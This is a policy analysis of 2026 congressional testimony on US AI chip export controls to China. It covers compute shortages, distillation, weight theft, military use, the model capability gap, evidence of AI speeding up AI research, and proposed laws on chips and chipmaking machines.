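Alperovitch called compute the "binding constraint", the one shortage that limits progress. His best evidence is a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the company's problem "has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips". DeepSeek's reported use of restricted Blackwell chips is consistent with that remark.

Alperovitch also quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek needs "twice the computing power" to match foreign competitors, and blamed this on the company's lack of access to the best technology. But in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang attributed the doubling to weaker model design and training methods in China, so DeepSeek was short of know-how as well as chips.

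DeepSeek is also unusual because it is backed by a hedge fund. Chan testified that Chinese AI companies, particularly startups, lack capital as well as compute. Alibaba, one of the largest, planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Mahmood also listed capital and talent among China's weaknesses. AI companies spend much of their capital on chips, so the lack of capital is one reason Chinese companies lack compute, and looser export controls would not give them more money.

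Some newer evidence comes from the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. The German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. If so, Alperovitch was right that access to American chips affects how quickly Chinese companies can build their largest models.

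Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but delayed it. One person told Reuters that American companies' safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which is based on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others roughly three to four times as large.

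Chan described other ways Chinese companies save compute. Many use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Some also store the weights as 4-bit numbers, which take up less memory. American companies use these methods too, but Chan said Chinese companies depend on them more. Compute is probably the tightest limit on the largest Chinese models, but better methods can partly make up for a shortage of it.

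### Chinese military use of AI and American chips

Alperovitch said that AI would transform "every battlefield" but gave no example of a Chinese military system that depends on American chips. Mahmood testified that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons systems "powered by Chinese AI technology". The headlines of the news stories he cited are about Chinese firms marketing intelligence on US forces and about AI satellite intelligence that helped Iran find targets. They do not mention weapons that run on Chinese AI, or which chips the firms used.

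The evidence that the Chinese military wants AI is better. Mahmood cited a February 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that the military was seeking AI for command, surveillance and targeting, including ways to detect American ships and submarines.

*Silicon Twist* (2022), from the same center, identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, before the October 2022 controls. Nearly all were American designs. In October 2025, Reuters reported that patents and papers from institutes linked to the Chinese military described work on Nvidia chips, including restricted models. Reuters could not tell whether the institutes had bought the chips before the controls began. In December 2026, the US attorney in Manhattan said that some customers in the Super Micro case had ties to the Chinese military, but prosecutors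 have not yet proved this in court.

Military institutes in China have used American chips, but public evidence does not show how much these chips improved any weapon. Some military programs, such as one that recognizes ships in satellite images, can run on very few chips, while training a leading AI model takes thousands. Export controls can make large training runs harder, but they are unlikely to keep a few dozen chips from a determined military laboratory.

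Beijing routinely accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies.

### Whether Chinese law turns every buyer into a military risk

Alperovitch testified that Chinese law can compel any company operating in China to cooperate with the military and intelligence services. He concluded that a chip sold to a civilian company could still support military use.

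He names no Chinese law in his testimony, but Mahmood cites Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law does not give the armed forces a general right to a company's computers. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 comes closer, since it lets the government requisition civilian property, but only after ordering a mobilization.

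Chinese officials reject the usual American reading of the intelligence law. In March 2019, Premier Li Keqiang said that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and would not. That assurance is hard to test because a company under secret orders could not disclose them, and Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party. A company's inability to refuse orders probably matters more than the law's wording.

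The January 2026 rule on H200s excludes military uses, but an honest buyer could promise to comply and later have to break that promise. American officials would struggle to find out.

Alperovitch then cited Section 744.6 of the US export regulations, which forbids Americans to support certain activities without a license, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and military intelligence. He argued that selling advanced chips to any Chinese company has "the potential" to support such activities. That is a much lower standard than BIS applies in practice. If a general possibility of compulsion were enough, BIS could hardly have approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Alperovitch seems to recognize this, because he asked for legislation that would take the risk into account.

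The compulsion argument also doesn't cover how likely the military is to demand a company's chips, or whether it needs them. China's armed forces can already get hardware from Huawei. The argument is strongest for chips that China cannot make and has few of, so it gives more reason to worry about B200s than about H200s, and more about H200s than about L20s.

### What Tencent's US designation does

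Alperovitch said the Defense Department had designated Tencent and other large Chinese technology firms as "Military End Users". His footnote cites a different list, which the department publishes under Section 1260H of the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act. That list names "Chinese Military Companies" that operate in the United States.

| | Section 1260H list | Military end-user rule |
|---|---|---|
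| Who decides | Defense Department | BIS, in the Commerce Department |
| Who it covers | Companies tied to the Chinese military or contributing to China's defense industry, among others | Armed forces, and others whose work supports military uses |
| Main legal effect | Limits what the Defense Department may buy | Requires a license to export certain goods |

The department added Tencent to its list in January 2025. Since June 30, 2026, a separate law has barred the department from contracting with listed companies, and from June 30, 2027, it will also bar indirect purchases of their products. The listing does not bar American companies from selling to Tencent. Tencent called its inclusion a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier.

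The error makes little difference for AI chips, since selling a restricted chip to any Chinese buyer requires a license. It matters more for Alperovitch's proposal to prohibit sales of "electronics of any type" to designated companies. If Congress applied that to the Section 1260H list, American firms could not sell Tencent an ordinary laptop. The department's listing is a reason for BIS to look harder at a license application from Tencent, but it does not show that Tencent uses its chips for the military.

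### AI that speeds up its own improvement

The third step of Alperovitch's argument is recursive self-improvement, which he describes as the point when AI systems "begin to meaningfully accelerate their own improvement". A better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, which helps them even more. In April this was mostly a prediction, but by November there was evidence that it had begun.

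*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week study of the American developer Anthropic by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

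The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are also getting better quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that their progress is becoming harder to measure.

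At least one American company has probably reached the threshold as Alperovitch defines it. Whether the lead becomes permanent depends on how much of the speed-up China can also get.

Measuring China's lag in calendar months could greatly understate how much the gap has grown. Suppose Chinese companies start seven months behind, and American progress then doubles in speed while Chinese progress does not. After a year, the Americans have made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese have made 12, so the gap has grown from 7 months' worth of progress to 19. But the calendar lag has grown only to nine and a half months, because the Americans were moving twice as fast when they passed China's new level.

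But Chinese companies can use AI in their own research and learn from American models and published papers. METR was comparing Anthropic's recent progress with the period up to October 2025, so the speed-up had probably started months before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 still came close to the best American models, so the faster progress had not yet put American companies too far ahead to catch.

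It might do so later. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that on a "naive extrapolation" full self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he also lists ways this could be wrong. Running many AI researchers takes a lot of compute, so the prospect of such acceleration is a good argument for keeping chips scarce in China. It is a weaker argument for "never", because a stolen copy of the leading model could give China much of the benefit at once.

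### Distillation, trade secrets and stolen weights

Mahmood thought the main danger was theft of American models and knowledge. He called distillation China's "easiest path" to American capabilities and described the theft of model weights as in some respects more acute than the theft of trade secrets, though he did not strictly rank the methods.

In the campaigns Mahmood described, a Chinese developer opens many fraudulent accounts with an American AI company. It sends the company's model huge numbers of questions, then trains its own model on the answers. Mahmood cited Anthropic's finding that recent campaigns had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax, a Chinese company, accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges.

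Distillation can also be done on a small scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

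Distillation is a common technique and is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing systems. When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard method. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Mahmood's evidence on trade secrets was the case of the former Google engineer convicted in January. The engineer had boasted in a Chinese chat group about his experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip computing platform, saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This knowledge could help a Chinese company get more out of the chips it has, but the company would still have to do the engineering.

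Foreign states have a plausible motive to steal a model's weights, since a copy gives them the model's full abilities without paying for the training. Mahmood cited insiders who believe that foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models, but he gave no confirmed case. At a congressional hearing that Defense One (2026) covered in July, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that Chinese intelligence would now be "looking at frontier model companies".

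None of these methods removes the need for chips. Training a distilled model requires them, and so does running a model from stolen weights. Serving a leading model to millions of users, or running thousands of copies to do research, would require a large number of chips. Export controls therefore limit what China can gain from theft, but they would not stop it from using a stolen model for a small number of valuable tasks, such as planning cyberattacks.

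None of the three witnesses simply said yes when Khanna asked whether distillation was the main threat. According to the House Select Committee Democrats, Mahmood said the United States was "not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if China decided to steal them. Alperovitch said Chinese companies used leading American chips in the training that follows distillation.

Khanna then asked whether the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and Chinese models, needed strengthening. Mahmood recommended giving it $50 million to $100 million a year, and Chan agreed that its work was important.

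### How far behind Chinese models are

Mahmood's figure of seven months comes from Epoch AI, which compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that measuring a lag in months is hard, because companies release models at intervals and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. An analyst can compare the Chinese model with the American model that scored just above or just below it, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results, and each method can give a different lag.

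Other researchers report the difference between test scores as a percentage. Rosen's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford University. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites another from Bloomberg Intelligence, and the state newspaper China Daily published a third in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The table also includes CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) and its joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

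| Date in 2026 | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's top model and the best Chinese model | 2.7% | Rosen |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June | Leading Chinese and American models | 6% | ChinaTechNews |
| July | Kimi K3 and the best American models in a 32-step simulated cyberattack | 17 steps against 28.5, on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
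| October | Leading Chinese and American models | About 3% | China Daily |

The percentages cannot be converted into months, and a small one can reflect a large difference in performance. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly is only three points behind one that answers 98% correctly, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

Kimi K3 sharply narrowed the gap with US models on some tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of websites and apps that users see. In a broader ranking by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, K3 trailed only those two models. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the overall gap at a couple of weeks.

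That overstated K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

American companies have released stronger models since July. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months as the United States restricts chips and distillation. That is a forecast, and the latest measurement here is the October figure of about 3%. Chinese models are probably still months behind, with the gap narrowest in some kinds of coding and wider in cyberattacks.

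### Whether a steady lag points to distillation

Mahmood argued that independent innovation would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models consistently a few months behind US models, whereas distillation "would naturally do so". A company that distills a rival's model has to wait for its release, then needs time to collect the model's answers and train on them.

However, the lag has varied. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers gaps of 4 to 14 months, and Kimi K3 later trailed by only weeks on some tests.

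A steady lag could also have causes other than distillation. Suppose better methods and larger data centers together triple every company's effective computing power each year. A company with half its rival's computing power would then stay about seven and a half months behind (log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63 years), even without any distillation. Leading Chinese companies probably have much less than half the computing power of their American rivals, so in this example they would be even further behind. Something has helped them keep up, possibly distillation, published research or more efficient designs.

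The delay to GLM-5.5 supports Mahmood's argument better than the lag does, because it appeared after American companies made distillation harder. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot switched to those companies' models when OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access, which suggests that it found the outputs valuable. K3's weakness in cyberattacks may be further evidence, since The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain it. American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so a Chinese company would struggle to collect good examples to learn from.

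Chan countered that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not "fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to original research that American scientists recognize, including new ways to reduce the computing needed for long texts. Anthropic's figures also fit his view, since MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the reported exchanges, but DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot made the Chinese models that drew the most attention in 2026.

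People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee six days after the House hearing, found strong evidence of distillation but called it "far from the only factor".

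Mahmood conceded that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that Chinese AI development is "largely founded" on it. Chan's position is better supported, though the delays in November suggest that distillation matters more to some companies than he implied in his testimony.

### Carson's question about Mythos

The week before the hearing, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that it was not releasing to the public. Carson said Anthropic was withholding it because hackers could use it to find flaws in the systems behind banks and critical infrastructure. He asked whether China would take the same precautions with a model that powerful.

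Carson asked whether a Chinese company would hold back a dangerous model. Alperovitch answered that the question was "not even a hypothetical", because China already requires researchers to report software flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly. His answer addressed what the Chinese government might do with the flaws rather than what a company would do with a model.

In the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, with no human defenders in the simulation. The testers took this to mean that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. Moonshot nevertheless planned to publish the weights within two weeks of releasing the model, which would let anyone with enough computing power run it.

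K3 was much less capable at cyberattacks than the leading American models, so its release does not show what a Chinese company would do with a model as powerful as Mythos.

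## Whether to sell chips to China or withhold them

Allowing more sales of American AI chips to China would immediately give Chinese developers more compute. For now, it would do little to weaken Huawei, because Chinese buyers want more chips than all their suppliers can deliver and Beijing decides how many American chips enter the country. These effects favor withholding the chips in the short term. The longer term is harder to judge, because a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from American competition. How much of their home market they can supply depends largely on foreign chipmaking machines, which China still buys in large quantities.

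### Alperovitch's case for selling nothing

In April, Alperovitch asked the government to grant no licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. He compared the sales to supplying rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. He wrote that in 1962 nobody would have licensed even America's "second-best technology" to Moscow for the revenue, or in the hope of getting the Soviets "addicted" to it. Today the second-best technology is the H200, since license applications for Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial.

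His case depends on timing as well as scarcity. If AI is starting to speed up its own development, compute that China gets in the next few years could matter far more than the same amount a decade later.

Feith (2026) argued in *AI and the American Dream*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that Chinese companies could use American chips to train better models and build stronger cloud platforms, then sell Chinese AI infrastructure to other countries. Nvidia would gain customers in China, but American cloud and AI companies would lose customers elsewhere.

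The rocket comparison is less useful for judging whether sales would discourage China from making its own chips. By 1962 the Soviet Union was already launching heavier spacecraft than the United States, so American sales would hardly have stopped its rocket program. But Huawei needs customers, and many of its potential customers would rather buy from Nvidia.

Alperovitch also recommended the AI OVERWATCH Act, which is milder than his own position. The bill would let the government keep licensing H200s unless Congress blocked a sale.

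### Chan's case for selective controls

Chan supported export controls to keep American technology out of China's military and to preserve the lead of the best American models. He thought existing restrictions on military-linked buyers, cutting-edge chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines already served both purposes. Beyond those restrictions, he wanted controls to be "selective and strategic", and he wanted the government to put most of its effort into AI at home.

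Chan worried about how Chinese companies respond when they cannot buy American chips. Developers that once used Nvidia chips by default now work with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, to make Chinese hardware and software run well together. He called the result a "closed AI development loop" that excludes American technology. He concluded that the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

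Chan did not say whether the H200 should be among the restricted chips, which was the main decision facing Washington. His reasoning could support either answer, because the H200 is useful for training large models, but selling it might keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei.

### Nvidia's case for selling older chips

In his December statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang said the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology". He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Under questioning, he argued that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government permits it, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that "totally unacceptable".

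Huang's written statement does not explain how sales to China would help, but one possible argument is that developers write software for the chips they have, so a Chinese company that trains on Nvidia hardware builds up code and experience that tie it to Nvidia. Huawei then loses the revenue and demanding customers it needs to improve. Under this reasoning, if the United States sells only older chips, it keeps its lead while making Huawei's business harder. Moolenaar's SCALE Act reflects part of this reasoning, since one of its aims is to crowd Chinese chipmakers out of their home market.

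Officials have defended the policy in similar terms. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. By December the White House was emphasizing the policy's restrictions. Its spokesman told Mollman and Feldman that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". That statement left open whether the White House still wanted to sell older chips.

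Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. Senator Jim Banks said the company spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill of his, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia's interest is a reason to check the argument against events in China's market, which provide some evidence.

### Whether American chips would take customers from Huawei

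Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cited. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more. Chinese chipmakers' share grew substantially while the controls were in force, as both Chan and Nvidia would expect.

However, the 41% share is a poor measure of how good the Chinese chips are. Washington had barred Nvidia's best products, and both governments disrupted sales of the weaker H20 during 2025. A supplier whose main competitor cannot sell freely will gain market share even if its products do not improve.

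Production is a better measure, but the figures for 2026 are still mostly plans and estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, whose figures Feith used, expects the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, since a B300 is about as fast as two and a half H100s. Huawei's plan for 750,000 of its 950PR chips would alone provide about 375,000 H100-equivalents, so the company would have to carry it out almost in full to approach the top of the institute's range. Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips, but it made that plan before the year began, and the plan relies largely on Chinese factories, which are short of capacity.

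On either estimate, Huawei can probably sell every AI chip it makes. Asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China have tripled, which suggests as much. During a shortage, an H200 mostly adds to China's compute rather than replacing a Huawei chip. The argument for selling would be stronger once supply caught up with demand, because Chinese buyers could then turn Huawei down.

During a shortage, sales could still slow Huawei by drawing away developers who would otherwise help it fix problems with its chips. DeepSeek, for example, went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. But Huawei's 950PR works more easily with software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which Chan said makes switching easier. Writing code for Nvidia may therefore tie Chinese developers to it less than it used to.

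### Whether Beijing would want its own chips anyway

Feith argued that export controls did not create China's drive for self-sufficiency. China came to dominate or make its own products in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones, none of which faced comparable American controls. He believed looser controls would not stop China from replacing American chips and would "subsidize" the effort.

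The first point is convincing about what Beijing wants. Chan himself dated China's plan to lead every major part of the chip industry to 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. But he said two rounds of American action kicked the effort "into high gear". The first round cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept ASML, a Dutch company, from selling its most advanced machines to China. The second was the 2022 and 2023 controls.

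Nvidia's old market share supports Chan here. After years of official support for Chinese chips, Chinese companies were still buying nine out of ten AI chips from Nvidia, whose products were better. Once Washington restricted those products, the companies had to accept worse Chinese chips, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers. Other things changed too, including the technology and Beijing's pressure on buyers, so the controls may not explain the whole shift.

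Feith's claim about subsidies fits chipmaking machines better than chips, because the machines help Chinese factories produce more. An H200 either competes with Huawei's chips or, in a shortage, adds to the compute available to Chinese developers. It does not help Huawei make chips, except perhaps indirectly if engineers use AI to design them.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the most direct evidence on this question. Chinese officials kept most of the chips out of the mainland, evidently because they expected unlimited imports to hurt Chinese chipmakers, as Nvidia's argument implies. But the restrictions also let Beijing prevent that harm. If it admits H200s mainly for training and steers companies toward Chinese processors for inference, as it reportedly did in July, American sales will meet the demand that Huawei cannot and leave Huawei the rest of the market.

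Feith suggested other possible motives. Some officials may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, or may have known that Chinese companies were already getting better chips through smuggling, rental and purchases abroad. If they were holding out, refusing to sell Blackwells could eventually lead Beijing to allow in more H200s. Whatever the motive, Washington cannot make China depend on the chips it offers.

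### How long a shortage holds back Chinese models

According to Feith, executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. They could be exaggerating to persuade the US or Chinese government to let more chips through. But the shortage appears to be real, because Chinese companies are paying very high prices for scarce hardware, and Moonshot reportedly expects its major releases to take about twice as long if it loses its rented chips.

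The roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong indicate how much the decision to sell could add to China's computing power. With Huawei's estimated output for 2026, Chinese companies would own about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including chips smuggled through 2025. Letting in the Hong Kong stock would add roughly 22%, or somewhat less if other chips that China imported this year are counted. The increase would be useful, especially for training, but Chinese companies would still have far less computing power than their American rivals.

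Huawei cannot end the shortage quickly. Chinese foundries reportedly aim to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one to two years. Five times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would be 4.4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship this year. Nvidia will presumably be shipping more by the time the foundries reach their target. Making more wafers also would not end Huawei's dependence on foreign high-bandwidth memory.

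Huawei partly makes up for slower chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 processors into one system, which Chan said performs strongly but uses more power than comparable American systems. This approach helps a company with plenty of chips and cheap electricity more than it helps a country whose main problem is making enough chips.

Even if China is short of hardware for a long time, its models may not fall equally far behind, because developers can also improve their methods or copy American models. Chan therefore expected controls to slow China without stopping it. Alperovitch could accept that forecast and still want a ban, because a temporary delay may justify accepting a stronger Huawei in the 2030s if the next two or three years decide who leads in AI. Chan argued that the winner will be the country that uses AI most widely across its economy, in which case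 the delay matters less and Huawei's growth matters more.

The evidence of faster AI research in late 2026 strengthens the case for withholding chips now, because it makes the next few years look more important than they did in April.

### Why chipmaking machines matter to the choice

A chipmaking machine can produce chips for many years, while a chip adds a fixed amount of compute and becomes outdated. Moolenaar said China bought $38 billion of foreign chipmaking tools in 2024. Alperovitch put China's imports at a record $51.1 billion in 2025, up from $10.7 billion in 2016. The 2024 and 2025 figures may not count the same things, so the difference between them is not a reliable growth rate.

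The most important restriction is on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. China cannot buy them, so its factories make advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometer light. That wavelength is too long to print the finest patterns in one pass, so factories split each pattern into several simpler ones and print them one after another, a technique called multi-patterning.

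Each extra pass takes time and can introduce a defect. If 98% of chips survive each pass, a design that needs 20 passes would leave 67% of the chips usable (0.98 to the power of 20). If DUV machines needed 60 passes for the same design, 30% would survive. Real processes are more complicated, but this is why Chan said multi-patterning severely reduces the share of working chips and raises the cost of each one.

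DUV machines are still good enough to produce competitive chips. Alperovitch noted that TSMC had made 7-nanometer chips with them in 2019, so nobody should have been surprised when Huawei's suppliers did the same. He wanted to extend controls to DUV equipment, and argued that restrictions on finished chips accomplish little while China can buy the tools to make its own.

China is developing replacements for imported lithography machines. SMIC, its leading foundry, has begun testing the first domestically made immersion DUV machine, which prints finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though Chan thought commercial use was probably years away.

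ASML has made much the same argument as Nvidia. It says a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report based on DIGITIMES. That may be true in the long run, but selling machines has a different immediate effect from selling chips, because an imported DUV machine increases the number of chips Huawei's suppliers can make.

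Beijing seems to see the same difference, since it rationed H200s while China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record. This makes sense if it wants self-sufficiency, because foreign machines help Chinese chipmakers while foreign chips compete with their products. For Washington, the worst combination would be to ban chips while leaving the machines available, because Huawei would then have a captive market and the means to supply it.

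### The MATCH Act in December 2026

The main proposal on chipmaking machines is the MATCH Act (H.R. 8170). American companies face tighter rules on selling these machines to China than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. If they did not, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign-made equipment that relies on American technology.

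Alperovitch supported the bill because American controls alone would not be enough. A Chinese factory that cannot buy a machine from California may be able to get one from Japan or the Netherlands. The US share of China's tool imports fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025, though these figures probably understate the role of American companies, since Feith said some of them supply China from factories in other countries.

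Servicing matters because the machines already in China need spare parts and regular maintenance. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) says the bill would in effect stop ASML from selling new machines to China and servicing old ones. Negotiators have since softened it. According to Faisal, ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The effect would depend heavily on the administration, which could license most of the work or very little of it.

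China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. JPMorgan estimates the MATCH Act's controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The Dutch government calls the bill unacceptable overreach. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

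In early December the MATCH Act was still not law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill along with the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts, and Faisal reported on December 4 that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval they needed. But on December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and warned that it might be delayed until the following year if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister was traveling to Washington that week to lobby against it.

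The same package would settle part of the dispute over chips. Faisal says it would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, compared with 24 months in the January text of the AI OVERWATCH Act. H200 sales would remain possible, so the package would stop short of the total ban Alperovitch wanted.

### What Beijing could do in return

Tighter controls could also provoke China to retaliate. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade measures, and Reiners notes that European companies suffered too. Feith says the Trump administration shelved its Affiliates Rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. A ban that Washington abandons under pressure could be worse than a narrower one that it keeps,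 because Chinese companies would have had time to switch suppliers and would then get American chips anyway.

Alperovitch warned of a "semiconductor Strait of Hormuz" in older, simpler chips. China aims to dominate these chips, with a target of 56% of the global semiconductor market by 2030. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, he said at the hearing that an iPhone contains three advanced chips and 150 basic ones. If China controlled the supply of basic chips, it could retaliate against the controls he was recommending. He proposed tariffs on Chinese chips inside imported products and investment in factories in the United States and allied countries.

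### Electricity, research and talent at home

Even a complete ban on chip sales would not give American companies the electricity to run more chips. Chan called energy the first gap in American AI. He cited a forecast that US data centers will use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 and about 9% of national demand. The Coalition for a Prosperous America cites a McKinsey forecast of 606 terawatt-hours, over 40% higher.

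China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Chan said it has built the equivalent of the entire American power grid in four years. The comparison somewhat overstates how much electricity China has gained, because about 80% of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their full capacity. Even so, China can connect new power plants much faster than the United States can.

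China has electricity but lacks good chips, so withholding chips targets its real shortage. But if American data centers run out of electricity before chips, selling an H200 to China takes less away from American users than the House Select Committee on China claimed. Chan recommended faster permits, quicker grid connections and more transformer production. Beijing also has leverage over some of that equipment, since China supplied 59% of American lithium-ion battery imports in 2025.

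Chan also wanted public money for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and for compute for university researchers, who have far less of it than AI companies do. Private companies have little reason to provide either. Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and developers abroad often choose them because they are cheap and good. Huang told senators that open models were important to American innovation. If the goal is for the world to build on American technology, free models that people want to use may achieve more than selling older chips to China, whose government limits their import.

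Carson warned at the hearing that the United States could damage itself by cutting research funding and limiting immigration. Chan testified that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. If the United States drives such people away, some will take their skills to Chinese companies, and export controls on chips will not bring them back.
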